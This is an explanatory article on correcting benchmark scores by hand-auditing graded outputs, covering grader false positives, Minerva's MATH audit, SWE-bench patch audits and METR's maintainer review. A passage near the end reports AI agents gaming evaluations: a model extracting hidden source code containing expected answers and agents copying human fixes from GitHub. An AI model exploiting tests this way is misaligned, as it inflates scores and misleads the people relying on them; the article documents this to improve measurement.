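# Hand-auditing a sample of graded model outputs to correct a benchmark accuracy figure

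## Reported accuracy, true accuracy and the errors of a grader

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. The published score is usually the percentage of answers marked correct. For most benchmarks, a program grades the answers and no person reads them. The program compares each answer with an answer key, runs it against tests or passes it to a second model to judge. Some of the resulting grades are wrong. To correct the score, an evaluator can read a random sample of the answers marked correct, work out what share is actually wrong and lower the score accordingly. The calculation is simple, but the result is trustworthy only under certain conditions. Researchers have used this method since at least 2022, when a Google team hand-checked a small sample of answers from its mathematics model Minerva.

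### From question to score

The model receives a question and produces an output, which may be a letter, a number, a paragraph or a change to a program. A grader then marks the output correct (a pass) or wrong (a fail). The reported accuracy is the number of passes divided by the total number of outputs. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader as logic that scores some aspect of performance, and allows one task to have several graders. Here, "grader" means the automatic procedure that gives the final verdict.

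True accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct by the standard the evaluator cares about. Usually that standard is the judgement of a competent person, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, define it in that way. They also give the simplest case in which the two accuracies come apart: a grader that accepts everything yields a score of 100% for every model, good or bad. A pass that is not correct is a false positive. (The opposite error, a correct answer that the grader rejected, is a false negative, and the basic correction assumes that there are none.)

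### How wrong answers pass

An answer-matching grader searches the model's output for the key. It needs a rule for outputs in which it finds no recognisable answer, and that rule can cause serious grading errors. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) gives an example from MMAD, an industrial inspection benchmark. The question was whether a part was defective, with the options Yes and No, and the model replied "The object is a nail." MMAD's grader picks the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, even if the resemblance is faint. The closest option was "Yes", which was also the key, so the grader marked the reply correct even though it didn't answer the question.

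Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 replies that did not follow the requested format. The model had chosen an option in only 23% of them, yet the grader passed 72%. When the researchers replaced the grader's rule with one that fails every unreadable reply, the accuracy of two models dropped by 21 and 22 points on the same outputs, while three models that answered with a clean letter kept their scores. Only part of that drop came from removing false positives, because the stricter rule also failed the 17% of the 110 replies that stated the right answer in words.

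Another loose form of matching accepts any output that contains the key, and a long answer is more likely to contain it by accident. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a study of how models handle conflicting information, the new system scored 48.9 under such a rule and 19.2 under a strict one, while the baselines' scores differed by a few points. The new system had 435 answers of more than six words marked correct, against 32 for a plain baseline.

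For code, the usual grader is a set of unit tests, short programs that run a piece of code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from an open-source project and asks for a patch, which is then graded by the project's own tests. These tests cover only what the project's developers thought to check. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a task from Django, a web framework, that called for a change in the text produced by a function named escape(). A second function, urlize(), reads that text when it processes links, so it needed a matching change. The patch from Trae, a coding agent, changed only the first function, but it passed every test because the tests examined the output of escape() and never ran urlize(). When Li and colleagues generated 1,014 additional tests for 211 of the benchmark's tasks, the success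 rates of ten leading agents fell by 4.2% to 9.0%.

The third kind of grader is a model acting as judge. It compares the meaning of the output with that of the key, so it can accept answers that a comparison of spelling would reject. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests the search for small details in crowded pictures, and its judge rightly accepted a book title in Chinese where the key read "One Hundred Years of Solitude". This flexibility can also lead the judge to accept wrong answers. For a question about the second item to the left of a monkey, the key was "Cat", but the judge accepted the tested model's answer, "A Hello Kitty doll".

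Estimates of how often patches that pass the tests are wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were incorrect. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports 26.8% for the same benchmark, but it used a stricter standard of correctness, because an auditor wrote new tests for each patch specifically to distinguish it from the reference solution.

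### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 500 questions and the grader passes 400 of the outputs, for a reported accuracy of 80%. An auditor reads 100 of the 400 passes, drawn at random, and finds 8 wrong. The false-positive share (false positives divided by passes) is 8% in this sample, close to the 7.8% above. If the same share holds among the 300 unread passes, the 400 passes contain about 32 false positives. That leaves 368 correct outputs out of 500.

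| | Really correct | Really wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | about 368 | about 32 | 400 |
| Fail | 0 (assumed) | 100 (assumed) | 100 |
| Total | about 368 | about 132 | 500 |

The top row rests on the audit. The bottom row rests on an assumption, because the auditor did not look at a single fail. The corrected accuracy, meaning the estimate of true accuracy that the audit makes possible, is then:

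corrected accuracy = reported accuracy × (1 − false-positive share)

0.80 × (1 − 0.08) = 0.736, or 73.6%

False positives are 8% of the passes, and passes are 80% of the outputs, so false positives add 6.4 points to the score. Subtracting 8 points and reporting 72% would overcorrect for them.

Chen and colleagues had people label all 1,800 outputs from six runs of their benchmark instead of a sample, so their data can be used to check the formula. The automatic grader passed 851 outputs, a reported accuracy of 47.28%. Of those, 61 were wrong, a false-positive share of 7.2%. The formula gives a corrected accuracy of 43.89%, compared with 44.06% from the human labels. The difference comes from three correct answers that the grader rejected.

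### Samples, strata and intervals

Most auditors cannot read every pass, so whether they can scale 8 wrong answers up to 32 depends on how they chose the hundred. In a random sample, chance alone decides which passes the auditor reads, and in the simplest version every pass has the same chance of selection. Answers picked because they look interesting can have a very different error rate. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), human graders rechecked a random sample of 100 out of 877 automatically graded requests, plus some that the researchers had selected on purpose. Excluding cases where a grader was unsure, the human and automatic graders disagreed on 7 of 99 requests in the random part and 7 of 21 in the selected part. An auditor who read only the selected requests would have overestimated the disagreement rate almost fivefold.

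Sometimes an auditor divides the list into parts, called strata, before sampling. One stratum might be all the passes on questions of one difficulty level. The auditor samples each stratum separately and weights its result by the stratum's size. If 300 of the 400 passes were on easy questions and 100 on hard ones, the auditor could read 50 of each and give the easy result three times the weight of the hard one. This guarantees that the auditor reads enough of the passes on hard questions, which a single random draw does not.

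Even with a well-drawn sample, the estimate depends on which outputs were drawn. A different hundred from the same 400 passes might have contained five wrong answers, or twelve, giving a corrected accuracy of 76% or 70.4%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range around the estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a known share of repeated samples, usually 95%.

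In an experiment in *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), experts looked at buggy programs and judged whether each bug had occurred naturally or a model had planted it. The planted bugs came in equal numbers from four strata: programs with one, two, three and four bugs. The experts were right 55.0% of the time, with a 95% interval from 48.1% to 61.7%. The interval includes 50%, so the result is compatible with random guessing.

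### Two quantities that share a name

Many papers call the false-positive share a "false positive rate", but in statistics that phrase means the number of false positives divided by the number of all wrong outputs, whether the grader passed or failed them. This strict false-positive rate equals one minus the grader's specificity, which Lee and colleagues define as the probability that the judge marks an incorrect response as incorrect.

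If the grader rejected no correct answers, 132 outputs in the worked example are wrong. The grader passed 32 of them, so the strict rate, which is the chance that a wrong answer passes, is 32/132, or about 24%. The false-positive share is only a third of that, 8%, because it divides the same 32 answers by all the outputs the grader passed.

The loose usage appears in careful work. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* describes a check of 216 patches that had already passed the benchmark's own tests. The programming site LeetCode ran its full hidden tests on them and rejected four, which the paper reports as "a false-positive rate of 1.85%". Because the denominator contains only patches that passed, the figure is a false-positive share.

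The name would hardly matter if the two quantities did not need different corrections. With no false negatives, the passes consist of all the correct outputs plus the wrong ones that slipped through. Write r for the strict rate:

reported accuracy = true accuracy + r × (1 − true accuracy)

Solving for the true accuracy gives a second formula, a special case of one that Lee and colleagues take from Rogan and Gladen's work of 1978:

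corrected accuracy = (reported accuracy − r) / (1 − r)

With r = 32/132, this again gives 73.6%. Using a rate in the wrong formula gives the wrong accuracy. If a reader takes the 24% for a share of passes, the first formula gives 0.80 × 0.76, or about 61%, which removes about 97 passes when only 32 were wrong. If the reader takes the 8% for a strict rate, the second formula gives 0.72/0.92, or about 78%, which removes only nine passes and leaves most of the inflation in place.

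On some benchmarks the mix-up would go unnoticed. The audit by Chen and colleagues found nearly the same false-positive share as the worked example, but a much lower strict rate:

| | Worked example | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | 400 | 851 |
| Outputs really wrong | about 132 | 1,007 |
| False positives | about 32 | 61 |
| False-positive share | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Strict false-positive rate | 24.2% | 6.1% |

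The two quantities have the same numerator, but the strict rate divides it by the number of wrong outputs and the share divides it by the number of passes. They are close when a model gets about half the questions right. As models improve, wrong outputs become scarce and the strict rate rises further above the share. A paper that gives a "false positive rate" without its denominator is therefore most misleading for the strongest models.

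An audit of passes measures the share directly, but calculating the strict rate from it also requires an assumption about the fails. This is a good reason to use the first formula.

### The demand for audit trails

Official guidance has begun to ask for such checks. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited comments on a draft guide until March 31, 2026, and described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advised evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to validate automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample and to report results with their uncertainty. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

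Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an essay accepted for the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, goes further and proposes the norm "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would accompany the score and describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests impose, what the makers did to keep the questions out of training data, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of a benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the trail would also include a separate score for that part. Ganhotra wants the same from companies that advertise results on their own private benchmarks, which outsiders currently cannot check.

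The argument relies on two reversals by OpenAI. The company introduced SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a more reliable measure of coding ability. In February 2026 it declared the benchmark unfit for judging the strongest models and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July 2026 it audited the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, found about 30% of the tasks broken, and withdrew the recommendation. By then the top score on that part had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI did not publish the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot recompute a score with the broken tasks removed.

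Grader errors also occur outside coding. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced a 13-point gap between two customer-service agents to a grader that had scored only about half of one agent's conversations and recorded the rest as failures.

A hand audit of passes would provide only part of the trail that Ganhotra asks for. It estimates, with an interval, how many of the accepted answers the grader should have rejected. It does not detect broken tasks that make correct answers fail, which were a large part of OpenAI's complaint about SWE-bench Verified. It also cannot reveal leakage, because a correct patch that a model memorised is still correct when the auditor reads it.

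## The Minerva audit: extrapolating from 25 hand-checked answers

In June 2022 Google introduced Minerva, a set of language models trained to solve problems in mathematics and science. The accompanying paper, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), includes an early audit that uses hand labels to correct a benchmark score. The team read two small sets of answers that had been graded correct. From the second set, which had only 25 answers, they projected how many problems in a test of 5,000 the model could really solve. Although newer models overtook Minerva long ago, the audit is still worth redoing line by line because it is short and any such projection has to make the same assumptions in some form.

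Both audits concern the 62B model, the version with 62 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The benchmark, MATH, is a collection of middle-school and high-school problems sorted into five levels of difficulty. The model writes out a solution that ends in a final answer. The grader extracts that answer, tidies its format and uses SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, to check whether it equals the answer key, so 1/√3 and √3/3 count as the same number. The grader checks only the final answer, so Lewkowycz and colleagues define a false positive as a right final answer with incomplete or incorrect reasoning.

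### Majority voting and pass@k

For a single attempt at a problem, the researchers ran Minerva with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. For repeated attempts, they added some randomness so that the solutions would differ. They had two ways to score a batch of 256 attempts at the same problem.

Majority voting groups the attempts by their final answer and submits the most common one. In *Minerva*, the Google research blog post announcing the model, Dyer and Gur-Ari (2022) explain that this works because the solutions take different steps but often arrive at the same answer. The other score, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes.

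Suppose 90 of the 256 attempts end in 12, 60 end in 15, one ends in 18 and the rest are scattered among other answers. Majority voting submits 12. If the correct answer is 12, the problem counts as solved under both majority voting and pass@256. If it is 18, the problem counts as solved only under pass@256, because one attempt got it right. Finding that attempt requires knowing the correct answer, so pass@k can't be used to answer an exam. Researchers use it to measure which problems a model can solve at least once in k attempts.

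On MATH, the 62B model scored 27.6% with one greedy answer, 43.4% with majority voting over 256 attempts, and 84.5% on pass@256. Pass@256 is the easiest of these to inflate because it requires only one correct final answer. If flawed reasoning has a 1% chance of reaching that answer on each attempt, it has about a 92% chance of doing so at least once in 256 independent attempts. Majority voting would almost always discard a correct answer reached this way, because flawed attempts scatter across many different answers. Lewkowycz and colleagues cite this as one reason they prefer single answers and majority votes as their main scores.

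### One greedy answer per question

For the first audit, the researchers drew 100 random MATH questions, 20 from each difficulty level, and read the 62B model's greedy answers. They reported the false-positive share, which they call the false positive rate. It was under 5% at level 1, 10% at level 2, under 5% at level 3, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. They estimated 8% for the whole benchmark. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same definition on newer models and also found that the share rose with difficulty.

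The plain average of the five shares is 11%, counting "under 5%" as zero. The estimate of 8% is lower because the researchers weighted each level by how often the model passes there, and it passes more often on easy questions. They do not report the weights, so the table uses invented ones that spread the worked example's 400 passes over the five levels.

| Level | False-positive share | Passes (invented) | False positives |
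|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 5% | 100 | 0 |
| 2 | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 3 | under 5% | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 15% | 60 | 9 |
| 5 | 30% | 40 | 12 |
| All | 7.75% | 400 | 31 |

Level 5 has by far the highest share of false positives, but only a tenth of the passes come from it, so it adds 3 points to the total instead of the 6 it would add with equal weights. Lewkowycz and colleagues call the weights "positive rates" in the earlier text and "true positive rates" in the version published at NeurIPS. If the later wording means they left false positives out of the weights, the estimate is slightly too low, because the levels with the highest share of false positives lose the most weight. With the invented numbers, the estimate would be 6.8% instead of 7.75%.

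It is also unclear how many answers the 8% is based on. The reported shares all fit a denominator of 20. Two, three and six false positives in 20 give 10%, 15% and 30%, and an auditor who found none in 20 would write "under 5%". But the text describes 20 questions per level, and a model with a greedy score of 27.6% would have passed only around 30 of the 100. To give exactly 15% at level 4, it would have had to pass all 20 questions there, which is hard to believe. More probably, the researchers read 20 correct answers at each level, 100 in all, and found 11 false positives. Otherwise, they audited about 30 passes, with only a few at the hard levels, and rounded the percentages.

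Putting 8% into the formula for corrected accuracy lowers the greedy score from 27.6% to 25.4%, a small correction. In Google's announcement, Dyer and Gur-Ari gave the share as "less than 8%", which made the correction sound even smaller.

### The 25 hardest passes

A share measured on single greedy answers tells an auditor little about pass@256, where one lucky attempt is enough. For the second audit the researchers therefore went looking for the passes they trusted least. About 2,000 problems were solved by pass@256 but not by majority vote. On 270 of these, the correct final answer had turned up only once in 256 attempts. They read 25 of the 270 solutions and sorted them into five categories, which they report as percentages. As counts they are:

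| Category | Solutions |
|---|---|
| False positive on a problem that depends on a diagram | 2 |
| Clear false positive: wrong method | 4 |
| False positive with a minor mistake | 4 |
| Correct, but with steps unexplained | 4 |
| Correct | 11 |

In one of the clear false positives, the model had to count the whole numbers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. There are 226 numbers in that range and four are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. The model took the first cube to be 25³, or 15,625, and the last to be 250³. It gave their logarithms as 4 and 7, computed 7 − 4 + 1 = 4, and subtracted that from 226 to get 222. In another, about a man who waters a cactus every 9 days and feeds it every 60, the model gave the least common multiple of 9 and 60 as 90 instead of 180, but still named the right day of the week.

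The model cannot see pictures, so it receives diagram problems as drawing code. On one problem, it reached the correct angle of 270° by adding 270° to the 0° angle of a triangle that the figure does not contain. Other solutions contain minor mistakes. On a question about a number pattern with one 1, two 2s, three 3s and so on, the model listed five 6s and five 7s and skipped a position, but still gave the right value for the thirtieth number. Lewkowycz and colleagues could not tell whether mistakes like this cancel out or whether the model ignores them and continues from the correct parts.

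The researchers say only that correct answers with unexplained steps would lose some points in a proper grading. But the example they print for this category is a false positive by their own definition, because the model reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The problem asks for sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) × sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4). The model added and subtracted inside the arcsines, as if arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5 were arcsin 0.9, and multiplied 0.9 by 0.1 to get 0.09. The two factors are actually about 0.805 and 0.112, but their product is also 0.09, because both products equal 0.5² − 0.4².

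The paper puts the share of false positives among the 25 answers at "roughly 30%", but the counts do not give that figure directly. The three categories labelled as false positives add up to 10 of 25 (40%), or 6 of 25 (24%) without the minor mistakes. Leaving out the two diagram problems, or counting half of the minor mistakes, would give 8 of 25 (32%), but the paper contains no explanation of the choice.

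### The projection

To correct the pass@256 score, Lewkowycz and colleagues divided the problems into two groups and used a different false-positive share for each. For the 43% of MATH problems that majority voting solves, they used the 8% found in the greedy answers. For the additional 84% − 43% = 41% that pass@256 solves, they used the 30% found in the 25 hardest passes.

| Problems | Share of MATH | False-positive share | What remains |
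|---|---|---|---|
| Solved by majority vote | 43% | 8% | 39.6% |
| Solved only by pass@256 | 41% | 30% | 28.7% |
| Never solved | 16% | – | 0% |
| All | 100% | – | 68.3% |

The calculation is 0.43 × 0.92 + 0.41 × 0.70 = 0.68, so the researchers estimate in the main text that the corrected pass@256 is above 68%. In the appendix, they show the same sum but print the result as 65%, which is probably a slip because the inputs don't support it.

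The projection removes about 16 points from the score, and 12 of them come from the 25 hardest passes, so the choice of "roughly 30%" matters. Using 24% gives 0.396 + 0.41 × 0.76, or about 71%, while using 40% gives 0.396 + 0.41 × 0.60, or about 64%. Counting solutions with minor mistakes as wrong therefore lowers the result by almost seven points, although only four solutions in the audit had such a mistake.

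### Why the result is supposed to be a floor

The researchers do not offer 68% as a best estimate. They say that the true figure is at least that high, and the claim needs five premises:

1. Among the problems that only pass@256 solves, those with a single passing attempt have the highest false-positive share.
2. The 8% measured on greedy answers also holds for majority-vote answers.
3. The hand labels are right.
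4. Sampling error is small enough to ignore.
5. The grader rejected no correct answer.

Treating 68% as a floor depends mainly on the premise that problems with a single passing attempt have the highest false-positive rate. The 25 solutions came from a group of 270 such problems, 5.4% of the test. The projection applies their 30% false-positive share to about 2,000 problems, of which some 1,730 had two or more passing attempts and were not sampled. If the premise holds, 30% is too high for those 1,730 and the projection underestimates the corrected score. If all of them had a sound solution, the score would be about 79%. If the premise is wrong and half of them were false positives, it would be about 61%.

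There is a good case for the premise. A flawed solution usually matches the answer key by accident, which is rare, whereas a model that can solve a problem tends to solve it repeatedly. Lewkowycz and colleagues argue similarly, describing the single passes as where the model is least confident. They do not mention that additional passing attempts also make false credit less likely, because pass@256 credits a problem falsely only if every passing attempt at it is flawed. If each passing attempt had a 30% chance of being flawed, independently of the others, two would both be flawed 9% of the time.

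But attempts by the same model are not independent, and a bad shortcut that works once may work fifty times. The obvious concern is problems with few possible answers. A model guessing evenly among the days of the week would be right about 37 times in 256 attempts, so the problem would never appear among the 270. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes 32 questions that a baseline model answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but only with false positives. Reading more of a problem's passes may therefore never turn up a valid solution, though this does not show how common such problems are among those with many passes.

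Reading the passing solutions to the hardest problems is still a way to check high pass@k scores. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, and it includes such a check because scores at large k might reflect guessing. The check covered every passing solution to the problems in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, on which a model succeeded at least once but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, after one ambiguous case was set aside for the untrained model. This procedure fits pass@k better than Minerva's does because it labels problems and not just single attempts. It also covers problems with several passing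 attempts, provided the success rate is low. The paper uses the counts as reassurance and does not project a corrected score from them.

Other researchers have built the reasoning check into the score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, which counts a problem as solved only if at least one attempt has both the right answer and valid reasoning. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) applies a measure of this kind to 50 hard problems, with 192 attempts at each and three votes on whether each solution is valid. One model solved 8 of the 50 when two votes were enough and 5 when the votes had to be unanimous. In single-attempt scores on the same problems, at one stage of a model's training, 11.36% of attempts had the right answer and 9.01% also had valid reasoning, which implies a false-positive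 share of 21%. At a later stage the figures were 13.79% and 9.57%, a share of 31%. Four years after Minerva, right answers to hard problems can still come with invalid reasoning about as often as they did in the Minerva audit.

### What the other premises contribute

The 8% false-positive rate from greedy answers determines the larger part of the final figure, 39.6 of the 68.3 points. Lewkowycz and colleagues apply it to majority-vote answers only conditionally, because they never audited those answers. Voting solves an additional 16% of MATH problems compared with greedy decoding, and these are presumably harder, which would raise the false-positive rate. But agreement among many attempts is some evidence of a sound method, and here too pass@256 requires only one sound attempt. Each extra percentage point in the rate lowers the projection by 0.43 points. If the rate were 15%, as it is at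 difficulty level 4, the result would be about 65%.

Labelling errors affect the projection more. Each of the 25 solutions represents 4% of a stratum that makes up 41% of MATH, so changing one label moves the projection by 1.64 points, or about 82 problems. If the arcsine solution is one of the 25 and counts as a false positive along with the ten the researchers labelled as such, the false-positive share rises to 44% and the projection falls to about 63%.

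Sampling error would remain even with perfect labels. The researchers apply the rate of roughly 30% in these 25 answers to the whole group as if it were exact, and they do not describe how they chose the 25. The 95% interval around either 6 or 10 false positives in 25 is more than 30 percentage points wide. A floor calculated from a sample with unusually few false positives would be too high, even if the single passes really were the worst of their class.

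Of the five premises, only the premise that the grader rejected no correct answer can be false without undermining the floor. This premise allows the projection to give no credit for the 16% of problems that never passed. The grader could reject correct answers. Before the researchers added SymPy, comparing tidied text gave the 62B model a majority-vote score of 42.2% instead of 43.4%, and the final version still marks an answer wrong if the algebra takes longer than five seconds. But wrongly rejected answers can only add to the number of problems the model really solved, so 68% would be too low as an estimate but still valid as a floor.

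## What the auditor counts as a false positive

The Minerva projection changed by almost seven points depending on whether solutions with minor mistakes counted as wrong. For code, the choice can matter far more. *Research Update* (2025), a small study by the nonprofit evaluator METR, gave an AI agent 18 real tasks from two open-source projects. The agent passed the projects' own tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff read 15 attempts, four of which had passed. One of the four did not do what the task required, and none could be merged into the project's code without changes, because all four lacked adequate tests and three had faulty documentation.

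The false-positive share is therefore 25% if the code only has to work and 100% if it has to be mergeable. Correcting for false positives lowers the 38% accuracy to 28.5% under the first standard and to zero under the second. Four patches are too few to estimate either share well, but a larger sample would not reconcile the two results, because the standards measure different things. An auditor who reads the outputs before choosing a standard can steer the result, even unintentionally.

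### Five standards

Auditors of mathematics and code use at least five standards, and each lets the corrected score support a different claim.

| A pass is a false positive if | The corrected score shows how often |
|---|---|
| the final answer is wrong | the model gives the right answer |
| the answer is right but the reasoning is unsound | the model can justify its answer |
| the code passes the tests but behaves wrongly | the code does what the task required |
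| the code works but a maintainer would refuse it | a project could use the code without further work |
| the model exploited the test | the model succeeds by doing the task |

Even an auditor who judges only the final answer needs a rule for how closely it must match the key. When a model judge accepted "A Hello Kitty doll" where the key read "Cat", the people checking it called the answer wrong, but another auditor could argue that the doll depicts a cat.

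Unsound reasoning is harder to define because flaws vary widely in severity. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* sorts them into types. In a serious case, a model writes the correct answer, x = 1003, with no justification after a series of confused steps. In a mild case, it divides by x without checking that x isn't zero, but the division is valid because the solution is x = 2. A teacher might take off a point for the missing check or might not notice it.

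*Beyond Correctness* (2025) applies a strict rule to such cases, instructing a model that audits solutions to treat the reasoning as flawed if it skips steps or if any step before a correct answer is invalid or unsupported. By that rule, the four Minerva solutions with unexplained steps would also be false positives, raising the total from ten to 14 of the 25, or 56%. Wang and colleagues also count jumps in reasoning, including a reply to a competition problem that gave the answer with no intermediate calculations. That reply contains no evidence of either sound or bad reasoning. Counting it as a false positive makes sense if the claim is that the model can justify its answers, but much less sense if the claim is that it can find them. The distinction matters most where guessing is easy. *CHAMP* (2024) found that four models of the time reached right answers much more often than they produced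 fully correct solutions, and it identified yes/no questions as a particular risk.

To find code that behaves wrongly, auditors often start by comparing a patch with the developers' own fix. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) classifies a passing patch as suspicious if it behaves differently from that fix. The researchers inspected 30% of the suspicious patches, about 77, and judged only 22 of them incorrect. Counting every difference as an error would have given three and a half times as many errors in the inspected group. They extrapolated from this sample, added 23 incorrect patches found by other means, and estimated that 11.0% of passing patches were wrong, which inflated the scores by 6.4 points on average. Differences are hardest to judge when the bug report doesn't specify the behaviour on some unusual input, because two patches can differ there and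 both be right. OpenAI has pointed out a similar problem with tests taken from past code changes. Developers wrote them to check one particular change, so they can be too strict for other valid solutions.

Maintainers, who decide what goes into an open-source project, may refuse code that behaves perfectly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a benchmark by the company Cognition whose tasks and grading criteria come from maintainers. One task is to add a function, LOG_WARNING(), that prints every warning in a C++ program. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and sent the rest directly to the same output stream. The user sees the same text, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING() prints, only the first line will move. The maintainer's criteria make this a reason to refuse the patch.

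Merging cannot stand in for a check of behaviour, because maintainers can also accept code that a behavioural audit would question. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 performance fixes that agents had written and maintainers had merged. Eight made the program slower at one of three workload sizes, and 14 changed its behaviour in ways their descriptions did not mention.

The largest effect from exploiting the test is in METR (2026), an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when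 the cheating attempts were discarded, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement.

The hard case is a correct patch that the agent copied. In its 2025 study, METR found that the agent had sometimes located the original human fix on GitHub, and excluded those attempts. A copied fix works and a maintainer would accept it, so an auditor who reads only the patch will pass it. To spot the copy, the auditor needs the record of what the agent did. When Cursor, a maker of coding tools, closed off such leaks and reran SWE-bench Pro, the score of Opus 4.8 Max fell by 14.1 points, while that of the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one point. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found a model judge highly effective at recognising unambiguous exploitation, but ambiguous cases still need a written rule.

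### Writing the rule before reading the sample

A hand auditor can borrow a procedure from FrontierCode. For each criterion, the maintainer decides in advance whether failing it would block a merge or only lower the score. The task's author then tries to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, as a lazy programmer might, and also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference. If the wrong solution passes or the valid one fails, the criteria need revision. An auditor can test a labelling rule the same way on outputs outside the sample, then apply it unchanged to the sample.

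It also helps to record the reason for each rejection. Suppose that in the worked example, the 100 audited passes include 8 wrong answers and 12 pieces of working code that a maintainer would refuse to merge. The corrected accuracy is 0.80 × 0.92 = 73.6% if the code only has to work, and 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% if it has to be mergeable. Readers can calculate either figure if they have both counts, but if they have only the total of 20 rejections, they have to accept the auditor's standard.

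### METR's maintainer study

In March 2026, METR published a larger study in which maintainers judged whether passing patches were fit to merge. Four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified, which includes tasks from all three projects. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: three versions of Claude Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the patches. The other 31 had failed and were included only to check for wrongly rejected work.

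The maintainers reviewed each patch in GitHub, as they would a real contribution, and either accepted it or requested changes. When they requested changes, they gave the main reason, which was that the patch did not fix the issue, broke other code, or had poor code quality. They also rated how close the patch was to being mergeable. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a given patch, but they knew that some came from people and could sometimes have guessed from the style.

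METR mixed the AI patches with 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 32 of those 47 (68%).

The review differed from normal practice in two ways that affect the comparison. The projects' automatic checks could not run on the old versions of the code, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, because the agents' instructions had not called for any. That made the review more lenient towards the AI patches than a normal review would be.

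On average, the share of AI patches that passed the grader was 34.9 percentage points higher than the share that maintainers would merge. After METR adjusted for how strictly the maintainers judged human patches, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.7. METR concludes that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would refuse roughly half of the passing patches.

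The adjusted gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had only one reviewer each, so their larger gaps could reflect the project's standards or the individual reviewer's. METR tested whether maintainers became harsher or milder as they reviewed different models' patches for the same issue, and found no sign of either.

### Dividing by the human baseline

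METR adjusts each rate by dividing it by the rate that human patches achieve. All the human patches pass the grader, so the grader's figure stays the same. Maintainers accept 68% of the human patches, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

The two published gaps are enough to work out the average rates behind them. Write A for the share of attempts that pass the grader and M for the share that maintainers would merge:

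A − M = 34.9

A − M/0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.47 × M = 10.7, so M is about 22.7% and A about 57.6%.

| | Grader | Maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI patches | 57.6% | 22.7% | 34.9 points |
| Human patches | 100% | 68% | 32 points |
| AI patches, divided by the human rate | 57.6% | 33.4% | 24.2 points |

METR divides because maintainers refused about a third of the human patches, which had all once been good enough to merge, so some of their refusals of AI patches must be noise too. The resulting 33.4% is the real share of mergeable AI patches only if all 47 human patches are mergeable, maintainers accept a mergeable AI patch as often as a human one, and they never accept a patch that is not mergeable. METR's calculation is a version of Rogan and Gladen's correction that assumes a reviewer who never accepts bad work, whereas the earlier version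 assumed a grader that never rejects correct work.

Relaxing these assumptions can widen or narrow the gap. If maintainers accept one unmergeable patch in ten, the share of mergeable AI patches drops to about 29% and the gap grows to 28 points. METR acknowledges that reviewers may have recognised some human patches. If recognition helped those patches, and maintainers would accept only 60% of equally good patches they didn't recognise, the gap shrinks to 20 points. Maintainers may also have been right to refuse the human patches, for instance because a project's standards have risen since the original merge. If they were right about all 15, there is no noise to correct and the raw gap of 34.9 points is correct.

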